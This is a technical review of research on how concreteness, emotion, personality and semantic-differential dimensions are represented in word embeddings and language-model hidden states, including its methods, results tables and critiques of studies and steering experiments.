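In a removal test, researchers take a property out of the vectors and see what gets worse. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) used this test in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* to find out whether concreteness explains why people and models agree about which words are similar.

Forty participants did an odd-one-out task built from 40 German nouns. Each question showed three nouns, and the participant picked the one that fit least well. The questions covered all 9,880 possible triplets, so every pair of nouns appeared with each of the other 38. Two nouns count as similar if people tend to reject the third noun shown with them. The same participants rated the nouns for concreteness afterwards, so the rating task could not have prompted them to sort by concreteness.

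Iaia and colleagues compared these judgements with five models by representational similarity analysis. This method can compare two systems that share no coordinates, such as a group of people and a word embedding. For each system, one lists how dissimilar every pair of items is, which gives 780 numbers for 40 nouns, and then correlates the two lists. They used one minus the cosine as the distance between word vectors, and a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs. The correlation with the human judgements was 0.53 for word2vec, 0.51 for fastText, 0.37 for BERT-large, 0.24 for BERT-base and 0.14 for GPT-2.

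They made a similar list for each single property, such as concreteness or frequency, in which two nouns are far apart if they differ a lot on that property. With the other properties held constant, the human judgements were related to concreteness (partial correlation 0.53) but not to frequency, word length or closeness in spelling to other words. The similarities from every model except GPT-2 were related to both concreteness and frequency, while GPT-2's were related to word length and spelling instead.

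To remove concreteness, the team predicted each coordinate of the word vectors from the concreteness rating y and kept only what the prediction missed:

w′ = w − (a + y·b)

Here a and b each hold one number per coordinate. The vector b points along the covariances between the coordinates and the ratings. The procedure in effect moves each noun's vector back along b in proportion to the noun's rating. Because the team used a regression that shrinks b slightly, a trace of concreteness may remain.

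Removing concreteness lowered all five models' agreement with people, by about 20 per cent on average. If fastText lost that much, its correlation would have fallen from 0.51 to about 0.41. Removing frequency, word length or closeness in spelling had no comparable effect. Subtracting an arbitrary variable from the vectors probably would not cause such a drop, since a random variable would account for only about 2.6 per cent (1/39) of the variation among 40 vectors.

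Iaia and colleagues conclude that concreteness substantially drives the agreement between people and models. Subtracting concreteness reduced the agreement by a fifth, so it clearly contributes, but most of the agreement rests on other aspects of meaning or on a form of concreteness that a linear prediction misses. The test also cannot separate concreteness from properties that correlate closely with it. If the abstract nouns among the 40 were more emotional than the concrete ones, subtracting concreteness would also have removed part of the difference in emotion.

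### What 40 nouns can support

The choice of nouns strengthens the result in one respect and weakens it in several others. The team grouped 811 nouns by their fastText vectors and took all 40 from a single group, so the nouns were already similar in meaning. This partly controls for topic, which would otherwise have been the obvious explanation. They then chose nouns that varied in concreteness and frequency.

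People had more reason to sort the nouns by concreteness because little else distinguished them. They would have sorted *trout*, *salmon* and *violin*, which are all concrete, by something else. The partial correlation of 0.53 therefore shows that people can rely on concreteness when a word list makes it prominent, but it is much weaker evidence of how far concreteness shapes similarity in the vocabulary as a whole. The list was biased against word length, since all the nouns had between five and nine letters, which left length little chance to matter.

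The selection of nouns was also somewhat circular, because the team chose nouns of varying concreteness using ratings that earlier researchers had generated automatically from word vectors. This favours nouns whose concreteness such vectors capture well. A concrete noun that embeddings wrongly place among the abstract ones would have been less likely to enter the sample as a concrete noun, and leaving out such nouns would make the models look more accurate. The analysis used participants' own ratings, but these cannot correct the bias in which nouns were chosen.

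The 780 pairs reuse the same 40 nouns, so they provide less evidence than 780 independent pairs would. A single noun with an odd vector or an unexpected second meaning affects 39 of them. The study is good evidence that, within one group of related German nouns, concreteness contributes to the agreement between people and several models, and frequency does not. Testing whether this holds for nouns in general would require many such groups, with nouns drawn at random from each.

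The table lists what the published studies of concreteness rule out as the complete explanation for a direction that orders words as people do.

| Rival explanation | Most relevant evidence | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or overfitting | Rothe and colleagues ordered 81% of pairs correctly on held-out words | Yes |
| Part of speech | Wartena found a correlation of 0.85 among English nouns alone | Yes |
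| Countability and word form | Strik Lievers and colleagues explain 46% of the variation in ratings with these and word class, too little to produce 0.85 | Very probably |
| Word frequency | Iaia and colleagues held it constant | For 40 German nouns |
| Topic | Iaia and colleagues took all their nouns from one group | In part |
| Number of senses | The norms do not record which sense people rated | No |
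| Imageability | Its ratings are too close to those for concreteness | No |
| Specificity | *Subjunctive* and *animal* show that it can differ from concreteness, but not which of the two a direction follows | No |
| Emotional content | Removing concreteness also removes any emotion that varies with it | No |

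## Is a single straight line the right shape?

A direction that tracks only concreteness could still misrepresent where concrete and abstract words lie in the embedding space. When researchers call a property "linear", they may mean that a linear function of the vectors predicts its ratings, that one direction contains all the information about it, or that equal steps along the direction correspond to equal steps in the rating. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

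### Three claims and a test for each

To test whether a linear function is enough to predict the ratings, researchers can fit a linear regression and a nonlinear regression to the same words, then compare their predictions for new words. For concreteness ratings, Charbonnier and Wartena's nonlinear regression does only slightly better than Rothe and colleagues' single direction, which suggests that a linear function does nearly as well. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* reports near-perfect correlations for language models, but these don't show whether a linear function is enough, because they come from a small neural network, which can also fit curves.

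A linear function can recover words' positions on a continuum even if the words lie nowhere near a straight line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies words for points on a continuum, such as historical years, in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Along the sequence of years, each principal component rises and falls like a wave, so the vectors trace a rippled curve. A linear probe still recovers the year, because a weighted sum of these waves can approximate a linear function of the year. The probe's error shrinks as it uses more components.

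To test whether one direction holds all the information, one deletes the direction and tries to predict the ratings from what is left. Let c again list the covariance of each coordinate with the ratings, and let ĉ be c scaled to length 1. Deleting this direction gives

w′ = w − (w · ĉ)ĉ

The covariances of the new coordinates with the ratings are c − (c · ĉ)ĉ, which is zero, so no linear regression on w′ can beat guessing the average rating for these words. This holds for any embedding and any ratings. The test is therefore informative only with a regression that can fit curves. Such a regression would succeed with the historical years, because some of the remaining waves depend on how far a year is from the middle of the sequence.

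Deleting the direction of the regression weights instead of ĉ can mislead in the opposite way. In Wartena's English vectors, the least-squares weights lie about 52 degrees from the difference of means, which points roughly along c. Deleting the weights' direction would leave about 79 per cent (sin 52°) of the length of c, and someone who then ran a linear regression might conclude that concreteness needs several directions.

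Checking whether equal steps along a direction match equal changes in rating requires a plot of ratings against projections, because the correlation can be high even when the changes are unequal. Suppose five words sit at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a direction and have ratings of 1, 1.2, 2, 4.2 and 5. The correlation is 0.96, but the first step raises the rating by 0.2 and the third by 2.2. If a smooth curve fits held-out words clearly better than a straight line, the steps are unequal. The bend may come from the rating scale, though, since nobody can rate a word above 5. Putting words in order requires only that ratings rise with the projection, even if unevenly.

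### Reading concreteness from a word's neighbourhood

The main rival to a direction does without a line altogether. *Uncovering Visual-Semantic Psycholinguistic Properties from the Distributional Structure of Text Embedding Space* starts from the idea that *beach* fits into a limited range of contexts and *thing* into almost any. The texts closest to *beach* should therefore form a tight cluster. The Neighborhood Stability Measure puts a number on this:

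1. A text-embedding model, which gives a whole sentence one vector, converts every caption in a large collection of image captions into a vector. It does the same for the word.
2. A search finds the k captions whose vectors are closest to the word's.
3. For each of those k captions, a second search finds its single nearest neighbour in the whole collection.
4. The score is the share of the k captions whose nearest neighbour is also among the k.

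If four out of ten captions have their nearest neighbour inside the group, the score is 0.4. A group that is well separated from all other captions scores 1. A group cut out of an evenly filled region scores lower, because captions near its edge often have their nearest neighbour outside it.

The researchers used three caption collections, the largest with about 12 million captions, and three embedding models. They compared the scores with imageability ratings for 4,848 words and with the concreteness norms of Brysbaert and colleagues. They chose k on a random fifth of the rated words and tested on the rest, so the method uses ratings only to set one number. The rank correlations for the best embedding model were as follows, with the other unsupervised methods for comparison:

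| Method | Imageability | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood score, 12 million captions | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Neighbourhood score, 9 million general passages | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Match between a word and images generated from it | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| How tightly a word's captioned images cluster | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Word frequency in the 12 million captions | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The neighbourhood score beats the other methods in the table and can score any word, whereas the method based on captioned images covered only 2.7 per cent of the words with concreteness ratings. The researchers did not compare the neighbourhood score with supervised predictors or with a direction. Ljubešić and colleagues' supervised regression reached a rank correlation of 0.887. If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, the neighbourhood score's rank correlation of 0.58 means that it puts about 70 per cent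 of word pairs in the right order, against 81 per cent for Rothe and colleagues' direction. The regression and the direction learned from thousands of ratings, so the comparison is not like for like, but it gives no reason to prefer neighbourhoods to a line.

The drop on general text is a bigger problem. Captions describe things that people photograph, so a caption collection has many near-identical sentences about beaches and few about gratitude. The score may partly measure how thoroughly the collection covers a subject. A direction in a static embedding trained on general text does not have this advantage.

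The two accounts are also compatible, since neighbourhoods could become tighter along a concreteness direction, and then both measures would work. To find out whether either measure adds anything to the other, one would compute the partial correlation between neighbourhood score and rating with the projection held constant, then between projection and rating with the neighbourhood score held constant.

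Concentration can also mean agreement between people. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, measured how similarly different people understand a word, using a large study in which each person gave the first three words that came to mind. Durstewitz put each person's answers into a sentence of the form "*beach* is associated with …" and converted it into a vector v with a sentence-embedding model. A word's sharedness is

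S = 1 − average over all pairs of people of (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) / 2

so it is 1 if everyone's sentence has a vector pointing the same way. Across 7,619 nouns and 721,353 responses, sharedness correlated with concreteness at 0.166, after Durstewitz had removed what the number of a word's dictionary senses predicts about each. Without that control, a word like *bank* could look poorly shared only because people had different senses in mind.

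A correlation of 0.166 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation. People agree slightly more about concrete concepts, but the difference is too small for the ratings to be measuring agreement. Durstewitz did not control for word frequency, and adds that the embedding may distinguish meanings more finely in some subject areas than in others. Each sentence also contains the word itself, which makes the sentences for that word more alike, perhaps more for some words than for others.

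### Emotion: a circle, a V or a line

Psychological theory predicts that emotions don't fall along a single line. James Russell's 1980 circumplex model places them in a circle on a plane whose axes are valence and arousal. More recent work often describes a V, in which arousal is lowest for neutral feelings and higher for both very pleasant and very unpleasant ones. A linear test can miss a V-shaped relationship completely. If five words have valences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and arousals of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, the correlation between the two is zero, although valence determines arousal exactly.

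Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for such shapes in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, then repeated the analysis on the larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They had each model name the emotion in Reddit comments that people had labelled using 27 emotions and a neutral category. Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA matched the human label only 19, 14 and 21 per cent of the time, respectively. For the comments where a model matched the label, Choi and Weber averaged the model's hidden states over all tokens. They trained a classifier for every pair of emotions and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between those two emotions.

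Classical multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into coordinates, gave a V-shaped layout with neutral near the tip of the V. Choi and Weber rotated and rescaled each layout to fit human valence and arousal ratings. The fit was better than chance at 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of LLaMA's 80.

The V is weaker evidence for arousal than it looks. The distances are classifier accuracies, which cannot exceed 1, so emotions that are far apart and emotions that are very far apart get nearly the same distance. When long distances shrink like this, scaling bends even a straight gradient into an arch. For example, in the waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for similarity that falls off exponentially along a sequence, the first component has opposite values at the two ends and the second has the same value at both. A model that represented only valence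 could therefore produce a V. Choi and Weber also got a significant fit with cosine distances, but a good match on valence alone might explain that. A better test would check whether *anger* and *sadness*, which are both unpleasant but differ in arousal, also differ on the second coordinate.

Choi and Weber's analysis of dimensionality has a similar weakness. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions share the variation, was about 17 out of a possible 19 for Gemma's 20 emotions. Gemma's classifiers averaged above 0.9, so most of the distances between emotions were nearly equal. Points that are all equally far apart fill every available dimension, so near-equal distances would produce a high ratio. At 16 of 42 layers, the largest dimension stood out from the second more than it did in shuffled data. They take this as consistent with a dominant axis resembling valence.

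Choi and Weber then compared the layouts with those from Isomap, a method that measures distance along a chain of near neighbours, which lets it unroll a curve. In one dimension, Isomap raised trustworthiness, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a layout preserves neighbourhoods, by a median of 0.161 for Gemma and 0.127 for Mistral. With more dimensions, the two methods differed by less than 0.03. They set Isomap's neighbourhood size to maximise this score, but that probably doesn't explain the one-dimensional gain, because the same tuning gave Isomap little advantage in higher dimensions. They conclude that the curvature is modest and that linear methods remain a good approximation.

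*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that emotions form a circle in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. For each of 27 emotions, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for neutral texts from the average for texts expressing that emotion. In Llama, the first principal component of these differences correlated with valence at 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Combining several components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, so arousal does not lie along any single principal component.

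To measure how circular the arrangement was, they divided the average distance from the fitted centre by the standard deviation of the distances, which gave 4.1 for Llama and 3.1 and 2.8 for the Qwen models. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.8, so only Llama's result clearly suggests a ring. Their steering results fit the V better. Pushing the hidden states towards pleasant valence raised the arousal of the generated text by 0.49 on a five-point scale, and pushing them towards unpleasant valence raised it by 0.22.

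### Steering towards joy and anger

Choi and Weber also tested whether their directions affect what LLaMA writes. They took the weights of the classifier that separates anger from joy, scaled them to length 1 and added them to the hidden states at three layers while the model responded to the prompt "Write one sentence." To try to follow the bend of the V, a second version first added the direction from the starting emotion to neutral, then the direction from neutral to the target. Three people rated 20 sentences per condition from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition each sentence came from.

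| Steering | Pleasantness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards joy, directly | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Towards joy, by way of neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Towards anger, directly | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Towards anger, by way of neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

Steering along the direction clearly affects the text, but pushes of the same size had very unequal effects. Steering towards joy left the sentences readable, while steering towards anger produced mostly gibberish, in which about 40 per cent of the recognisable words were expletives. There was no unsteered condition, so we can't tell how much of the pleasantness after steering towards joy came from the steering. Choi and Weber suggest that the push towards anger moves the hidden states off the curve into regions the model has never encountered, or that the model's later training weakened its handling of negative emotion.

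Steering through neutral did not restore coherence, a result they call inconclusive. It may also be a poor test of the curve, because adding two vectors in succession to the same hidden state gives the same result as adding their sum once, so the hidden state does not pass through neutral.

### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features need more than one dimension. Days of the week are their main example. On a line, Monday and Sunday would have to be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. On a circle, day number α can sit at

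(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

and every day is next to the right two. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and a feature for dog breeds might consist of separate directions that never occur together, so neither would be irreducible.

To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed similar ways and scored each group by how hard it was to split. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circle for days ranked 9th, the one for twentieth-century years 15th, and the one for months 28th.

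Models also use the circles, at least sometimes. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions such as "What month is four months from January?", and Mistral 7B correctly answered 125. Engels and colleagues moved the hidden state to another day's or month's position on the circle and set the rest of it to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer.

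This disproves the claim that one direction holds all the information, but linear functions can still read it, since the cosine and the sine are each a linear function of the hidden state. Engels and colleagues likewise call their features linear in that they lie in a flat subspace and non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension. They also acknowledge that they found few interpretable examples and that their definitions are purely statistical.

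A later paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle but doesn't use the circle for calendar arithmetic. To find the month six months after August, it adds six and eight in base 10, then converts 14 to February. Karkada and colleagues show that months also form circles in simple word embeddings because of how often they occur together in text. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this theory to celestial objects, which form a sphere. None of these examples is a dimension on which people rate words. Concreteness is such a dimension, but it has two ends, so there is no reason to expect it to form a circle.

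### Line, curve or clusters?

A smooth line or circle can fit a handful of points even if the model represents nothing between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for the days of the week, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved a hidden state around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at a late layer changed the output smoothly, but the hidden state there maps almost directly onto the output, so this smoothness is weak evidence of a continuous representation.

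Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose hidden states would fall between two days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days moved the hidden state towards the centre rather than around the circle.

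The hidden states for each day varied widely across 32,799 excerpts from web pages. Most of that variation came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained. They caution that days are already discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

The same kinds of test would apply to a psychological dimension:

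| Test | Straight line | Curve | Separate clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of individual words with middling ratings | Along the line between the ends | Between the ends, but off the line | Close to one end or the other |
| Distance through near neighbours, compared with straight distance | About equal | Longer | Gaps with no near neighbours |
| Output after small equal steps at an early layer | Changes steadily | Degrades or changes unevenly as the steps leave the curve | Flat stretches, then jumps |

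Wartena's averages allow a crude version of the first test. Each group has at least 5,000 English nouns, so with the scatter Wartena found, chance would put the middle group's average only about 0.015 off the line between the other two averages. The actual distance is five times that. The bend is therefore probably real, although the nouns in the middle group may simply share some other property, such as having several senses.

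The averages cannot rule out clusters. If half of the middling nouns lay near the concrete end and half near the abstract end, their average would still fall in the middle. This is a realistic possibility because Pollock found that raters often split over such words. A histogram of the 6,249 nouns' individual projections would show whether they form one hump in the middle or two towards the ends.

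## How are the directions for different dimensions related to one another?

Words vary on many dimensions at once, and the directions for those dimensions need not be at right angles. People who call something kind often call it soft too, and vectors learned from text might reflect that link.

The cosine between two directions can differ greatly from the correlation between words' positions on them, because the correlation also depends on how much the word vectors vary along each axis. Suppose the vectors have nine times as much variance along one axis as along another. Two directions lying 45 degrees to either side of the first axis, in the plane of both axes, are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, but words' positions on them correlate at (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8.

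### Coordinates and components of word2vec

In the 300-number word2vec vectors that Google released, psychological dimensions are spread across many coordinates rather than each having its own. Across 12,344 words with published norms, 238 of the 300 coordinates correlate reliably with concreteness and 208 with valence, but no coordinate correlates above 0.39 with any norm. This is unsurprising, since rotating the space does not change word2vec's predictions.

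Principal components follow the shape of the cloud, and several of the largest do match norms.

| Component | Best-matching norm | Correlation | Words at one end | Words at the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word frequency | 0.42 | *implement*, *evaluate* | *cherub*, *hussy* |
| 2 | Concreteness | 0.64 | *rotor*, *compressor* | *cynical*, *arrogant* |
| 4 | Age at which people learn the word, multiplied by its length | 0.43 | *intracranial*, *physiological* | *grab*, *hang* |
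| 5 | Valence | 0.50 | *splendid*, *vibrant* | *harmful* |
| 7 | Dominance | 0.38 | *articulate*, *communicator* | *barren*, *hellish* |

The match for component 4 is the least convincing, because the measure was devised to fit that component. The component correlated about equally with age of learning (0.36) and length (0.35). Their product, meant as a stand-in for specificity, correlated more strongly than either one alone. Arousal has no component of its own, and its strongest correlation is only 0.27, with component 2, which matches concreteness.

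The words at the concrete end of component 2 are nouns for machine parts, and the words at the abstract end are insulting adjectives, so part of speech and emotional content are confounds here too.

Nor does concreteness belong to component 2 alone, since its ratings also correlate at 0.39 with component 1 and at 0.28 with component 4. Positions on different principal components are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations add up:

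0.64² + 0.39² + 0.28² = 0.64

The best combination of the three components therefore correlates with concreteness at √0.64 = 0.80. The direction that best predicts concreteness combines several components and shares some of its variation with frequency and with whatever component 4 measures.

### Emotions and personality traits in one space

In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) took the valence, arousal and dominance ratings of nearly all of the 13,915 words in the norms, regressed them on the leading principal components of the words' GloVe vectors, and used the regression weights as directions. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. The regressions used only 18 to 80 components, so overfitting was negligible with so many words.

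Raters disagree most about arousal. Correcting for rater disagreement gives 0.77 for valence, 0.76 for dominance and 0.70 for arousal, and roughly halves the gap between valence and arousal.

The words closest to the ends of the three directions suggest some overlap. *Wonderful* and *superb* are at both the pleasant end of valence and the in-control end of dominance. The calm end of arousal includes *shelf*, *drawer* and *cottage*, which are also highly concrete.

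Plisiecki then computed a direction for each of 27 emotions from 58,009 Reddit comments that people had labelled. A comment's vector was a weighted average of its word vectors, and its rating for an emotion was the share of labellers who chose that emotion. These fits were much weaker, from 0.12 for relief to 0.45 for gratitude. Plisiecki removed the component shared by the 27 directions, then measured the cosine between each one and the valence, arousal and dominance directions. The last column below shows how far each emotion's dominance is above or below the value predicted from its valence.

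| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Dominance beyond valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | +0.59 | +0.04 | +0.40 | −0.13 |
| Joy | +0.48 | +0.09 | +0.46 | +0.03 |
| Caring | +0.04 | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Sadness | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| Fear | −0.44 | +0.29 | −0.44 | −0.04 |
| Anger | −0.45 | +0.26 | −0.35 | +0.06 |

The emotions fall in a sensible order on valence, and fear and anger have the highest arousal of all 27. Dominance adds little to valence, since the two correlate at 0.96 across the emotions. Plisiecki notes that anger has more dominance than its valence predicts and fear has less, which fits the theory that anger leads people to confront a threat and fear leads them to avoid it. But the gap in dominance between anger and fear is only 0.10, about the same as the standard deviation of dominance over all 27 emotions (0.09). Love is also as low in dominance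 as sadness, which the theory does not predict.

The 0.96 depends on the choice of emotions, so it doesn't prove that the valence and dominance directions are nearly identical. These 27 emotions vary widely in pleasantness. A list with more pairs like anger and fear, which are about equally unpleasant but differ in control, would probably give a lower figure.

Plisiecki also placed the Big Five, five broad personality traits, in the same space. The data came from 307,313 people who answered a questionnaire with 300 statements, 60 for each trait. Each statement's vector came from its words, and its rating was the correlation between people's answers to it and their scores on the trait. Conscientiousness pointed towards pleasantness (0.42), control (0.45) and calm (−0.24 on arousal). Neuroticism pointed weakly towards unpleasantness, and extraversion mostly towards high arousal (0.34). The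 fit for agreeableness was not statistically significant.

Each trait has six narrower facets with ten statements each, which is barely enough data for the method. Only 6 of the 30 facet regressions reached the usual significance threshold, and chance alone would produce one or two. The correlations were as high as 0.80, but fitting two components to ten random numbers would typically give about 0.47. Vulnerability, one of the six, came out as slightly pleasant even though it is a facet of neuroticism.

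Some of the odd placements come from the wording of the statements. Sympathy came out on the unpleasant side, perhaps because its statements mention other people's suffering. The low end of openness contained many words like *senate* and *legislative*, since one of its facets is about political views. Plisiecki therefore says the method captures the language used to measure a trait, not the trait in isolation.

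### Evaluation, potency and activity in language models

Osgood found the dimensions of evaluation, potency and activity by studying correlations between people's ratings on many scales. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* looks for the same pattern in the embedding matrices of language models. An embedding matrix contains a fixed vector for each token, called a static embedding, which the model looks up before its layers process the text.

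The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers used the 301 words that are single tokens in the models and 28 scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. For each scale, they took the differences between the embeddings of ten pairs of opposites, scaled each difference to length 1, and averaged them. They measured a word's position on the scale by the cosine between its embedding and this average. In three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, these positions correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The correlations were somewhat lower in Llama and Qwen models.

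In a principal component analysis of the words' positions on the 28 scales, the first three components explained between 40 and 55 per cent of the variance, less than in the survey ratings.

| Component | Survey ratings | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad–good, sick–healthy | Bad–good |
| 2 | Passive–active, slow–fast, with *lazy* and *soft* against *sword* and *army* | Blank–colourful, bland–savoury, with *plain* against *spicy* |
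| 3 | *Tornado* and *puppies* against *chair* and *box* | Excited–calm, fast–slow |

Evaluation is clearly the main component in both the models and the survey. The models' third component resembles activity, but their second is closer to vividness than to potency, as the researchers acknowledge. Even in the survey, the scales on the second component suggest activity, and only the words at its extremes suggest strength.

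The researchers correlated every pair of scales in the survey, then did the same with the words' positions along the corresponding directions in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82 for the survey's words and 0.73 for the model's whole vocabulary. The cosines between the directions also matched the survey results, with a correlation of 0.76. For example, the kind–cruel and soft–hard directions should be closer together if people rate kind things as soft.

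The 0.76 agreement partly reflects the direction of the scales. Some run from good to bad (kind–cruel) and others from bad to good (foolish–wise), and reversing a scale flips the sign of all its correlations and cosines with other scales. Suppose that, with every scale running from bad to good, the survey correlations average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the cosines average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the two correlate at 0.5. Reversing half of the scales at random would raise that correlation to about 0.87 without any change in the model or the ratings. The model does have to get the signs right, but it could do so just by distinguishing the good end of each scale from the bad end.

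In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, two of the same researchers, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), repeated the work on hidden states. They used 360 words and 32 scales from the same survey and tested two Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. To get a vector for a word, they put it in four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens. They used the hidden states from layer 8 of the small model and layer 40 of the large one, where their early tests had shown the clearest structure.

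Correlations between the words' positions and the ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to just over 0.8, and were slightly higher in the small model than in the large one. The first three components of these positions accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variance. Kozlowski and Boutyline also analysed the 32 direction vectors themselves, without projecting words onto them. The first three components of the vectors accounted for over 45 per cent of the variance in the small model and over 33 per cent in the large one.

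Of the model's three components, only evaluation closely matched its counterpart in the survey. A canonical correlation analysis tested whether the three components matched when taken together. This method finds the mixture of the model's components and the mixture of the survey's components that agree best, then the next best pair, and so on. All three pairs agreed closely. Two unrelated sets of three components over 32 scales would typically give canonical correlations of around 0.3, so high values are evidence of a real match. The result shows that people and models share a three-dimensional space of scales, but not that potency and activity are the natural axes of that space.

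### How much shared variance should one expect?

Both studies compare their three components with a baseline in which the directions have nothing in common. In that baseline, any three components would hold 10.7 per cent of the variance with 28 directions (3/28) and 9.4 per cent with 32 (3/32). By comparison, 40 or 50 per cent looks like a lot of shared structure.

The baseline is too low because it assumes that word vectors vary equally in every direction. If one principal component held 30 per cent of their variance and the rest were spread evenly over 1,000 others, each of 28 random directions would lean very slightly towards or away from the dominant component. Because the words vary so much along that component, it would supply about 30 per cent of the variance in their positions on the 28 directions. The first three principal components of those positions would hold roughly 37 per cent,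 although the directions have no meaning.

A small sample of words adds to the problem. Even if the word vectors were spread equally in all directions and the directions for different dimensions were unrelated, the three largest of 28 components would account for about 16 per cent of the variance among 301 words by chance.

Analysing the direction vectors, as Kozlowski and Boutyline did, does not avoid this problem. The difference between two arbitrary words also tends to point along the directions in which the word vectors vary most, so directions made from arbitrary word pairs would share variance too. A fairer baseline would come from building each direction from ten pairs of words drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeating the analysis many times. How much higher this baseline would be depends on the model. In word2vec, the variance is spread fairly evenly, with 254 components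 needed to reach 95 per cent of it, against 280 after shuffling the numbers within each vector. Other embeddings can be much more uneven.

The results also depend on the choice of scales, as they did for Osgood. If half the scales have an obviously good end, evaluation will account for a large share of the variance in any system that distinguishes good from bad. This weakens the claim that three dimensions capture most of meaning, but it does not bias the comparison between people and models, because the survey ratings use the same scales.

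Neither problem explains why the pattern of overlap resembles the one in the survey. Random directions in an uneven cloud of word vectors would also overlap, but we would not expect them to overlap most for the pairs of scales that people link. The agreement of 0.82 between the two sets of correlations is therefore better evidence of a shared structure than any percentage of variance.

### Off-target effects of steering

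If two directions overlap, moving a word along one also moves it along the other. For a word w and two directions u and v of length 1,

(w + c·u) · v = w · v + c·(u · v)

so a push of size c along u shifts the word's position on v by c times their cosine. With a cosine of 0.3, three tenths of the push ends up on the other scale. This is simple geometry, and says nothing about whether the model's answers follow the word's position.

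*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* tested this by steering. The study pushed the vector of a word like *winter* towards *beautiful* by 35 per cent of its length, then restored the original length. It then asked the model whether it associated *winter* more with, say, *kind* or *cruel*, and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. It repeated this for the ten pairs of opposites on each scale, presenting each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first option would cancel out.

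Steering a model along the direction for one scale also changed its answers on another scale, and this off-target effect grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales' directions. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, the effect averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. It was smaller in the larger models but followed the same pattern.

In the 2026 study, Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed hidden states by 33 per cent of their length at a single layer, and only at the word's own tokens. They did not directly steer the token from which the model produces its answer, so any effect had to pass through the model's representation of the word. Steering *piano* towards *beautiful*, for instance, could make the model more likely to call it *soft*. Again, the cosine between the two directions predicted the sign and size of the effects.

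Steering had much smaller off-target effects in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 3-billion one, but its effects on the steered scale were also about ten times smaller. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is harder to steer in general. The smaller off-target effects therefore don't by themselves show that larger models keep the dimensions further apart. One could compare how far the dimensions overlap in the two models by dividing each off-target effect by the effect on the target.

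These experiments show that the overlap has consequences, but a forced choice between two opposites is a narrow test. In the 2025 study, the answer options were the words the researchers had used to build the directions. Pushing *winter* towards *kind* may therefore raise the probability of the word *kind* without changing much else that the model would write about winter.

### Noise or meaning?

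Researchers disagree about why the directions overlap. One view is that the overlap is mostly a side effect of having a limited number of dimensions. A model can represent far more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. The small remaining overlaps cause unwanted interference between features.

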